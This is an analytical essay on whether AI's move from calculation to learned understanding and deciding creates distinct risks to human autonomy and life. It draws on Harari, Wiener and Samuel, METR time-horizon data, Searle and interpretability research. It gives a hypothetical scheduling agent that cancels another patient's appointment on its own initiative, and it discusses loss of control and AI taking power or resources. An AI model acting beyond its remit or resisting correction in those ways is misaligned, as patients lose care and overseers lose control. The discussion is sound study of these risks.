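# Does AI's move from calculating to understanding and deciding create new risks to human autonomy and life?

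## The claim, the words it uses and the test for a new risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as answering questions, recognising faces or choosing a move in a game. For most of the history of computing, a programmer wrote out the steps and the machine carried them out. The leading AI systems now get most of their behaviour from training on large amounts of data. Some writers conclude that computers have moved from calculating to understanding and deciding, and that this change threatens people's freedom to run their own lives and, in some cases, their survival.

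Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, is among the most widely read of these writers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, he compared AI with a knife. A knife is a tool, he said, and the person holding it chooses whether to cut salad or murder someone. He described AI as a knife that can "decide by itself whether to cut salad or to commit murder" (*An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, transcribed by Digital Watch, 2026).

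Murder is a crime of intent, so the word implies that AI has a mind. But Harari said in the same talk that AIs "don't have a body or a mind" and that there is "zero evidence" that they can feel anything. Without that implication, his claim is that AI can make the selection itself, whereas a person made it with every earlier invention.

Harari had drawn the contrast before, in September 2023, when he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" and pointed out that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima, as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. In *Nexus* (2024), he instead wrote that "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent." He argued that knives and bombs do not choose whom to kill, but AI can process information for itself and so replace people in making decisions. His examples were mortgages, jobs and prison sentences. Infobae's *Yuval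 Noah Harari* (2026) summarises a July 2026 interview in which his example was an armed drone that picks its own targets.

Calling AI an "agent" instead of a "tool" settles less than it seems to. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that computer scientists use "agent" for a kind of tool that extends what a person can do, while in law an agent extends the legal personality of the person it acts for. A program can therefore be an agent in the computer scientists' sense and still be a tool. Harari's claim requires a stronger sense of the word, in which an agent decides for itself what it is used for.

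His best worked example falls a little short of that. He told Nathan Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that social media companies gave their algorithms the task of keeping people on the site for longer, and that the algorithms learned that hatred and fear did this best, though nobody had instructed them to spread outrage. If he is right about the facts, the algorithms chose only the means to a goal the companies had set. The knife in the Davos talk chooses the goal as well. The choice of means alone can support a substantial argument about AI and human freedom, but it is a different argument from one about AI choosing its own goals, and much of the disagreement about Harari's claim comes from people thinking he is making one of these arguments when he is making the other.

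### Three positions

Harari mostly argues that AI is dangerous because it does understand and decide, and so can act against people. This can be called the argument from capability. At Davos he told the half-legendary story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and then lost the country to them. Harari said rulers understand that a hired soldier has a mind of his own, but do not see that AI could take power from them in the same way. Infobae reports a version of the argument that involves no treachery. In it, AI would displace people to get electricity and computing power, as people displace animals when they clear a forest to build a city.

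The argument from incapacity starts from the opposite premise, that AI is dangerous because it does not truly understand and people give it decisions anyway. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued along these lines in the 1970s. Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, has recently made a short version of the argument. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an exchange in which someone objected to Shah that any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed that this describes what the systems are, but he thought it understated the practical stakes, because the systems can have the effects that worry him without having agency, if people deploy them as though they had it.

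Both arguments lead to the same worry, that a bank, a hospital or an army acts on choices no person made. They differ on whether improving the systems makes them more dangerous. If the danger comes from the systems' capability, it grows as they understand more, so evidence of rapid progress should alarm people who accept that argument. If the danger comes from what the systems lack, understanding more makes them safer, at least until they reach whatever machines cannot have, so the same evidence should be partly reassuring.

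The same author can hold both views. Harari, who says that machines can decide, told Gardels in 2024 that the AIs of the day "are idiots", brilliant in one narrow field and useless outside it. He compared them with a tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is very powerful inside a legal system. (He was speaking before the present generation of systems, whose range is much wider.) Gardels built an argument from incapacity on this in Noema's *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, where he likened Harari's "AI bureaucrats" to Adolf Eichmann as the philosopher Hannah Arendt described him, an official who did enormous harm without thinking.

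The tool view rejects the premise behind both Harari's and Shah's worries, that AI is a new kind of participant. On this view, AI remains an instrument, and its risks come from the people and institutions that build and use it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) defends this view outright. It argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility, whereas AI systems get their purposes from outside. When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the variation comes from random parameters that its developers deliberately included. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer modifies it like any other equipment. On this argument, calling AI an "agent" is worse than imprecise, because it draws attention away from the companies and authorities that ought to answer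 for the results.

The point about responsibility is strong, but the definition settles less than it appears to. If agency requires consciousness, no unconscious machine can have it, whatever the machine does, so the definition does not help answer the question of harm. Someone at a company put randomness into the chatbot, but that does not mean anyone there chose the answer it gave.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes a milder version of the view that AI is a tool. In this version, AI continues the earlier digitalisation of government offices, and officials keep their moral agency by using it for set purposes. The paper also lists difficulties for this view: a handful of global firms supply the systems, the systems' inner workings are hard to see into, and responsibility spreads over a long chain of developers, buyers and overseers.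 But long before governments used AI, citizens complained that government was opaque and that nobody in it was responsible, and the paper rightly makes the comparison with government before AI central.

### The argument in three steps

Put as an argument, the claim that AI's move to understanding and deciding creates new risks has three steps. Each can fail separately.

1. AI differs in kind from earlier computing, because it can understand and decide. This fails if the systems turn out to carry out steps that people fully specified, only faster and in greater number, or if older software already did the same thing.
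2. The difference opens specific routes to harm. This fails if nobody can trace a path from the understanding or the deciding to a person who is worse off, or if ordinary precautions close every such path.
3. Those harms would not arise without the difference. This fails if a rulebook, an ordinary program or a human official in the same post does the same damage on the same scale.

A reader can accept the difference in kind without accepting the rest of the claim. AlphaGo, the Google system that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, is one of Harari's favourite examples because it found ways of playing that no human had taught it. This is good evidence that a machine can come up with something new, but AlphaGo's new ways of playing didn't hurt anyone.

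Someone who argues from incapacity has to reword the first step. For them, the new thing about AI is that it performs well enough to get the job but lacks something the job requires. The other two steps stay the same. Most defenders of the tool view dispute the last step. They accept that the harms are real but deny that the harms depend on anything the machine understands or decides.

### The words

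Several of the words in this dispute have two meanings, and people slide between them without noticing.

Calculation means carrying out steps that a person has fully specified in advance. Learned behaviour comes from fitting a system to data or rewards, and no person wrote the rules behind it. A language model, such as a familiar chatbot, is a system that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model or other learned system that runs in a loop, with tools (such as a web browser or access to files) that let it act towards a goal over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight, but this is better treated as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale that runs from a person controlling the whole task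 and handing over only the dull parts to the AI working entirely alone. It notes that most products sold as AI agents do not yet work entirely alone.

That scale measures machine independence, meaning how far a system operates without a person directing or approving its steps. Engineers usually call this "autonomy", which is unfortunate because autonomy is also what people fear losing. A person's autonomy is their ability to form their own aims and act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar idea when it lists a risk to people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, though forming an aim matters as well as being informed about it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes IBM as saying that the "autonomous nature" of AI agents could affect how well individuals think critically and act independently.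 That sentence mentions both kinds of independence and could easily be read as saying that people lose whatever independence machines gain.

A machine's independence and its effect on human autonomy can vary separately. *Unmitigated?* also quotes the software company Salesforce on a system that might send emails a sales manager never reviewed. That system is fairly independent, but it leaves the manager's life much as it was. A scoring program that prints a number for a bank clerk has almost no independence. Yet if the clerk refuses every applicant below a set score, an applicant who wanted to open a shop loses considerable autonomy.

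"Understanding" also has two senses. A system has functional understanding of a subject when its internal models of that subject let it answer and act correctly in new cases. For example, it could work out that two drugs are dangerous together even though no text in its training mentions the pair. Full understanding is functional understanding plus whatever a given author says machines lack, such as experience, a stake in the outcome or a moral conscience. Because authors differ on what machines lack, two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it understands.

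Once functional understanding is distinguished from full understanding, the arguments from capability and incapacity no longer contradict each other, because both could apply to the same system. A system needs only functional understanding to be capable of harm. The argument from incapacity requires that the system lack full understanding and that the missing part matter for the decision at hand. Its defenders do not always show the second.

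Deciding means selecting one of several courses of action to serve a goal, without a person making that selection. Judgment is deciding while being responsible for the outcome and understanding what is at stake for those affected. Harari's claim is about deciding. He told the audience at Davos that, for now, people cannot get "moral evaluations" from AI, which comes close to saying that it lacks judgment. Delegation is handing a decision over to a system, whether by a formal rule or by habit. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they oppose. Harari named it as the main risk in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for readers of *Nexus*.

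"A threat to life" covers at least three things: the death of individuals, such as a patient who gets the wrong treatment; killing in war, as in the drone example; and human extinction. On extinction, *Nexus* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than a third of whom gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that bad. The survey records opinion because human extinction has never happened, whereas people can count and investigate cases from hospitals and wars. AI would also cause these harms in different ways, so a drone picking the wrong house is weak evidence about whether AI could end the species. Harari's knife comparison has to cover all three.

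### The test for a distinct risk

A risk is distinct if it depends on a system's understanding or deciding, and if neither ordinary software nor a person in the same job would pose it in the same form or on the same scale. The test compares the risks when an AI system, ordinary software or a person does the same job.

Suppose a nurse has to give a 20-kilogram child a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram. The correct dose is 300 milligrams, but a worn key on the nurse's pocket calculator registers the zero in 20 twice, so the display shows 3,000. The child may die. A tired colleague who misplaces a decimal point can do the same harm, as can a misprint in a dosing table. A doctor chose the drug and the calculator did arithmetic that anybody could repeat on paper, so the accident doesn't depend on the calculator understanding or deciding anything. The risk fails the test because it isn't distinct,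 but it is still deadly, since the test doesn't measure how serious a danger is.

Suppose a learned system reads the patient's record and chooses the drug, but chooses badly for people with a certain rare kidney condition. A program with written rules could make the same mistake in every hospital that runs it, but somebody wrote the faulty rule, so an auditor can find and correct it. A doctor could make the mistake without a written rule, but it would affect only that doctor's patients, and another doctor may well choose differently. The learned system can make an error that nobody wrote into it, in a kind of case that nobody foresaw, and repeat it wherever hospitals use the same system. That combination is a candidate for a distinct risk, and it is narrower than the risk of being prescribed the wrong drug, which has always existed with doctors.

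A sceptic could still object that doctors share textbooks and teachers, and that a whole profession can be wrong for decades. The difference in scale may then be a matter of how quickly and uniformly an error spreads. We need evidence about real systems to know how large that difference is.

Whether an AI system is deciding also depends partly on how people use it. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) observes that doctors may still use even agentic AI as a supporting tool, much like the decision aids they already have. A doctor who reads the record and weighs the system's suggestion has chosen the drug, but if that doctor approves four hundred suggestions a day without opening a file, the same software is making the decisions.

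## From written rules to learned behaviour: what changed inside the machine

A doctors' practice might get a few hundred messages a day from patients. Most are requests for repeat prescriptions or questions about rashes, but occasionally a patient describes the start of a heart attack. A programmer could automate sorting the messages by urgency with a written rule, a trained classifier, a language model or an AI agent. These methods arrived in roughly that order, and each leaves more to the machine than the one before.

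### Sorting the messages

With a written rule, a nurse and a programmer list phrases such as "chest pain" and "can't breathe". The program then applies a fixed function $f$ to each message, where $f(\text{message}) = 1$ (urgent) if a listed phrase appears and $0$ (routine) otherwise. People specified the whole rule and the machine only checks messages against it, so this is calculation in the strict sense.

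Suppose a patient writes, "Chest feels tight and my arm has gone numb." The message contains no phrase on the program's list, so the program marks it as routine. The mistake could kill someone, but anyone who reads the list can see why it happened. Adding "chest feels tight" to the list fixes it without affecting messages that don't contain those words.

The trouble is that nobody can finish the list. Patients misspell words, play down their symptoms and write "no chest pain today, thanks". An experienced nurse copes with all this, but she can't write down the rule she is using. A trained classifier gets round the problem by working from nurses' past choices. The practice collects 20,000 old messages that nurses marked as urgent or routine, and fits a formula to them. In a simple version, each word has a number attached, called a weight. The program adds the weights of the words in a message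 to a starting value, which gives a total $z$, and then turns $z$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose training has set the starting value at −3.0 and the weights at 1.5 for "chest", 1.2 for "tight", 1.8 for "numb" and −2.0 for "refill". Every other word in these examples has a weight of zero. The message about the numb arm gets $z = -3.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 1.5$, which gives a score of 0.82. If the practice treats anything above 0.5 as urgent, the classifier marks as urgent the message that the phrase list missed.

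Then someone writes, "Chest tight all night, inhaler empty, need a refill." Now $z = -3.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 - 2.0 = -2.3$, the score is 0.09, and the message goes to the bottom of the pile. A nurse would have rung the patient at once. The weight for "refill" is negative because most people in the old records who asked for a refill were fine, not because anyone at the practice thought that asking for one makes a tight chest less worrying.

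Training searches for the values of these numbers, called parameters, that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the scores are from the nurses' labels. A common choice is $-\ln p$ for a message that a nurse marked urgent and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a routine one. If the inhaler message had been among the old records, marked urgent, its loss would be 2.4, compared with 0.2 for the numb arm message. Training would then adjust every parameter that contributed to the bad score. A single step with a step size of 0.1 would raise the starting value and the weights of "chest", "tight" and "refill" by 0.09 each, which would move the score from 0.09 to 0.13. Training consists of many thousands of such steps.

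The weights for "chest" and "tight" changed too, so other messages with those words now get different scores. When someone repairs the phrase list, only the entries they edit change. With a classifier, people choose the labels, the shape of the formula, the loss and the cut-off, and fitting sets the weights. An auditor looking for the error has to examine the weights and then the records that produced them. That is feasible with a few hundred words, but much harder with millions of parameters that don't correspond to words.

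A language model needs no old messages from the practice. The receptionist types an instruction: "Sort these into urgent, soon and routine. If it could be an emergency, put it first." Developers have already trained the model on an enormous amount of text, using the same basic method as for the classifier, except that the model has to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). For any stretch of text, it gives a probability distribution:

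$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{all the tokens so far})$$

The loss is again $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. After the inhaler message and the instruction, the model might give 0.90 to "urgent", 0.08 to "soon" and 0.02 to "routine". The surrounding software takes the most likely token or draws one at random in those proportions. If it draws at random, about one run in fifty gives the patient the lowest priority. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) puts varied answers first in its list of ways that AI models differ from traditional software. This difference is weak, since programmers could make a 1950s computer choose its outputs at random.

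The receptionist's instruction didn't define "emergency", and the company that built the model didn't either, at least not for this practice. The model learned what the word means in training. If it puts a message about an overdose in the wrong pile, the cause may be the wording of the instruction, the training text, the later training to follow instructions or chance, since the model's output is partly random. The practice can't find the cause by reading anything, so it has to run a few hundred test messages, compare the results with a nurse's, reword the instruction and try again.

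An AI agent goes on to do something about the message. It opens the patient's record, sees a hospital stay for asthma, checks the calendar and books a slot for that morning. Here the mathematical object is a policy, which maps situations to actions:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

The situation $s_t$ contains the instruction, the message and everything the agent has read so far. The action $a_t$ might be to open a record, ask the patient a question, book a slot or stop. Its result becomes part of the next situation, $s_{t+1}$, and the loop runs again. In most current agents the policy is a language model, and the tokens it produces are commands that other software carries out.

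The loop makes errors harder to find because they build on one another. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent and uncorrected, a run of twenty steps has only a 67 per cent chance of being right throughout. If the agent finds no free slot, it might also make one by cancelling another patient's diabetes check, which nobody had told it to do or forbidden. The practice may find the error in the log of the agent's steps, or only when the diabetic patient arrives for the cancelled check.

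The practice partly decides how much of this happens without a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's independence separately from its capability. A receptionist could approve every booking the agent proposes, or the same agent could run all night and leave a log for the morning. They also describe a very independent agent with almost no capability, which can only use a calculator but works through sums all day unsupervised.

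### Does anything come out that nobody put in?

People argued about whether a machine could go beyond its instructions long before any machine could sort a message. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, a description that also fits the phrase list.

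Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by saying that machines often took him by surprise. He thought that people who considered this impossible were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. That reply is weaker than it looks, because a phrase list can also surprise its author, for instance by flagging "no chest pain today", and still contain only what the author put there. His better reply comes later in the paper, where he proposes building a simple machine and teaching it much as one teaches a child. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, and this is a fair description of the people who train language models today.

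An essay in The American Scholar defends Lovelace's position in modern terms, arguing that computers are valuable precisely because they can't think, which lets them preserve our thoughts in executable form. The phrase list does preserve a nurse's thoughts. But no nurse ever thought of the −2.0 on "refill", so it is hard to say whose thought that number preserves. It does preserve the programmer's thought that fitting old records was a good idea, but nobody can tell from that thought what will happen to the patient with the empty inhaler.

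The dispute sharpened in 1960, when there was a learning machine to argue about. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people didn't put in. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) uses checkers as its example. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to things such as pieces won and mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time to review past games and changes the weights to those that fit best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly beat the person who wrote them. The method is similar to the message classifier's, but uses won games instead of nurses' labels.

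Wiener then asked whether people could correct a machine like this in time. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task. Even a working off switch wouldn't help operators who didn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they get no information about their body's position.

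Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the famous checkers program, replied that September. A photograph with Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*, shows him playing against it on an IBM 7090. Samuel wrote that a machine is no genie and has no will, and that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (Pessimists Archive, *The Original AI Doomer*). Any intentions the machine seems to have, he argued, are either ones the programmer specified in advance or ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules. He concluded that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

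Wiener was unlikely to find this dilemma frightening. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) explains that in cybernetics there was no essential difference between a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target, because feedback explained both. So Wiener and Samuel disagreed about people as well as machines. Samuel took it as obvious that a will is more than a control process, while Wiener didn't think his warning depended on machines having a will.

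Others on Samuel's side compared computers to knives, a comparison that Harari now uses against them. In an article printed with an interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the computer scientist Robert Fano called a computer dangerous in irresponsible hands, "just like a knife". Wiener had once held a similar view. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener saw in machines only the danger of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel preferred this earlier view. He called the later Wiener almost paranoid and his fears "largely unjustified", though he admitted that Wiener hadn't foreseen how fast and complex computers would become.

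Samuel's claim about foresight fits present systems poorly. No programmer "specified in advance" the weight on "refill", let alone an agent's plan to cancel a diabetes check. He could still argue, from the second half of his claim, that the behaviour follows from rules the programmer laid down, with the training procedure as the rule. But this stretches "the programmer's intentions" to include things the programmer would have forbidden. His denial that machines have a will holds up better, since nothing in the four machines requires one. He was also surely right that people remain responsible for what they build and switch on, which Wiener never denied.

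Samuel's verdict on Wiener's fears covers the years up to 1981, when the computers that ran banks and factories mostly followed written rules. It is weak evidence about learned systems, the kind Wiener was warning about. Wiener's claim about originality has held up very well. Whether his claim about speed holds depends on how people use the systems. A receptionist who approves each booking can catch the cancelled check, but after a night of unsupervised bookings the correction comes too late, as he described.

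### "It's all still arithmetic"

People still make a simpler version of Samuel's objection today. The chip that runs the agent multiplies and adds numbers, just like the chip that runs the phrase list, and training is arithmetic too. Programmers specified all these operations in advance, so on this view the machine is still calculating, and describing it as understanding or deciding adds nothing.

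A clerk could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand. But a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one a second, the clerk would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token such as "urgent", so people can't practically check a model's answer by following its calculations.

The larger problem is that the description is equally true of a payroll program, a weather forecast, a classifier that misses the asthmatic patient and one that doesn't. Knowing that the system does arithmetic doesn't help a practice manager work out whether the inhaler message will get through. Programmers specified that the machine would multiply by the weight, but not that the weight would be −2.0, and the outcome depends on that number. Similarly, the nurse's brain consists of cells passing chemical signals to each other, but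 this doesn't settle whether she read the message properly.

A defender of the objection can answer that some properties never emerge from arithmetic, however complex. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and perhaps simulated understanding is likewise not real understanding. That is a serious possibility for full understanding, but not for sorting and booking, because an appointment that an agent makes is a real appointment, and a patient it moves to the back of the queue has to wait.

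Still, the point about levels removes an argument against machine understanding without providing one in favour. Someone could use the same words to defend a giant table that stored a good answer to every message anyone had ever sent ("yes, it's only looking things up, but that is just the lowest level"), yet the table would understand nothing. Only experiments can tell such a table from a system with functional understanding.

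### How long the tasks have become

An agent that books an appointment does a few minutes of human work. The best-known measure of how much longer a task agents can complete comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI system on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve, like the classifier's, that gives the system's chance of success for each task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

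GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The longest horizon therefore grew at least 270-fold in about three years.

The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it would fail. David Rein of METR wrote, as Lee reports, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With the Mythos result, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

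METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

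METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly states that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a system can work unaided. People often confuse the two. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, for example, introduces METR as testing how long AI systems "can autonomously handle" difficult tasks. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a 16-hour horizon may finish in a few hours, which should worry anyone who takes Wiener's point about speed seriously.

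"Half the time" is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent bar does not measure reliability. He is plainly right in the case of the practice, which would not keep an agent that booked the correct appointment only half the time. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter but has grown in a similar way.

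METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes. Sorting patients' messages differs on every count. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far shorter tasks than METR's chart. At an 80 per cent success rate, he says, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would predict. This evidence is a good reason not to read the horizon as a forecast for offices and hospitals, but the finding of enormous growth on well-defined software tasks still stands.

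METR's November update also included work that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training needs a loss or a reward, which is harder to define when people can't say what counts as a good result.

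### Degree or kind

Increases in speed, scale and time horizon are changes of degree. Payroll programs were already faster than clerks in the 1950s. A change of degree can still matter a great deal, for example when a machine becomes fast enough to finish before anyone can step in.

There are four better candidates for a change in kind. The oldest is behaviour that nobody specified, which Samuel's checkers program already showed. The second is that people can now set goals in plain language. A receptionist who can't program can redirect the system with a sentence, but the system relies on its training to work out most of what the sentence means. The third is generality. Samuel's program could only play checkers, whereas the model that sorts messages can also write to an insurer or fix the practice's website. Its makers never listed everything it might do, so they can't have tested it all.

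Action, the last candidate, is a poor one on its own. Thermostats act, and Wiener thought in 1960 that automatic machines that didn't learn were probably already part of the preparations for nuclear war. If there has been a change in kind, it is that AI can choose from a wide range of actions, in ways nobody wrote down, to serve a goal that somebody stated in everyday words. Ordinary software never did all of this together.

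A human receptionist also follows rules she couldn't write down, takes instructions in plain English, does a dozen different jobs and cancels appointments on her own initiative. This combination clearly separates AI agents from ordinary software, but it makes them more like the people they might replace. Anyone who claims that an agent poses a risk that a human receptionist doesn't must therefore point to some other difference, perhaps its speed, the number of practices running the same model, or something the receptionist understands and the agent does not.

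## Whether AI systems understand

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that replies by looking up stored answers in a giant table. Critics of language models think these systems are a cleverer version of Block's table, while defenders think training has put something quite different inside them. The dispute is partly about what "understand" means and partly about facts, some of which researchers can now check by looking inside the models.

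### The case against

The Berkeley philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself in a locked room. He can't read Chinese, but people push sheets of Chinese characters under the door, and he uses a rulebook in English to choose which characters to send back, recognising them only by their shapes. The rulebook is so good that the native speakers outside think another native speaker is answering. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

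One objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that he is only one part of the room. A computer's processor doesn't understand anything by itself either, and the objection is that understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes Searle, the rulebook and the notes he makes as he works. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

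That answer is less decisive than it sounds. The man can correctly summarize the last sheet when asked in Chinese, but he has no idea what it was about when asked in English. A defender of the systems reply can say that he now has a second set of abilities that he can't access, just as he can't access the workings of his own neurons. Searle found this absurd. Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that it seems absurd only because we picture a book of manageable size. No one could finish a large language model's arithmetic by hand in a lifetime, and nobody has reliable intuitions about what a process like that can understand.

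Nobody wrote a language model's rulebook; it comes from training. Searle's argument still applies, because it is about following rules, wherever they came from. Searle also allows that the room could give perfect answers. If the sheets were messages to a doctors' practice in Shanghai, patients with heart attacks would still get their appointments in time. So even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't limit what a machine can do.

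In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between the form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They predict that such a system will fail at some tasks, and illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and pretends to be one of the islanders. It manages small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and she has some sticks, and asks what to do, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

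Current models give usable advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that people have written a lot about bears, and that the octopus would fail on anything sufficiently new. But this reply makes their prediction hard to test, because nobody knows in advance how new a situation must be. Their argument also covers only systems trained on form alone, and many present models train on images as well as text. Bender and Koller accept that a connection to the world could supply some of what is missing, but Searle rejected this idea when critics proposed giving the program a camera and a robot body. He answered that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols.

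In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the processing that computers do extremely well, which for Smith includes learned behaviour as well as calculation. Judgment requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone who judges can tell their picture of a patient from the actual patient, and cares if the picture is wrong. Smith takes up the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. A model could mark the message about the empty inhaler as urgent without caring whether the patient can breathe. Smith claims that neither rule-based AI nor machine learning has shown how to build a machine that judges, but he doesn't claim that such a machine is impossible.

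Paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical (a letter that sets out Catholic teaching), says that AI systems do not understand what they produce. No test score could refute this claim if "understand" has the sense that Smith's judgment requires, but experiments can provide direct evidence about it if the word means functional understanding.

### Features and facts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks these systems do understand. He agrees with people who call them autocomplete that they predict the next word, but he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences."

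Hinton's argument needs more support. A program that only counts which words tend to follow "The best pet is a" will output "dog" without understanding anything about pets. Hinton's point is about very accurate prediction, and whether that produces anything more than better counting is an empirical question. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, answer it with findings from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. They start from a common view in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and distinguish three tiers of understanding: concepts, facts about the state of the world, and principles.

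Their main evidence for concepts is a "feature", a pattern in a network's internal activity that responds to one particular thing. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. It responded to the bridge's name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions in other languages and pictures of it, and it responded most strongly only to that bridge. The researchers then raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model usually answered that it had none, but now it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

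The last step is important because a feature could track the bridge without affecting the output. Changing the feature changed what the model wrote, so the model was using it. Whether the feature counts as a concept depends on what else a concept requires. Beckmann and Queloz call it a functional analogue, and Searle could accept every detail of the experiment and still deny that the model understands anything.

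The second tier covers both fixed facts, such as which city the bridge is in, and facts that change as a situation develops. The best evidence on changing facts comes from a board game.

### The model that never saw the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour each disc is now, because later moves may have changed it.

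Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the model had to predict the next move. The lists didn't state that there was a board, that E3 is next to E4, or that discs change colour. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, so the model couldn't learn strategy from them.

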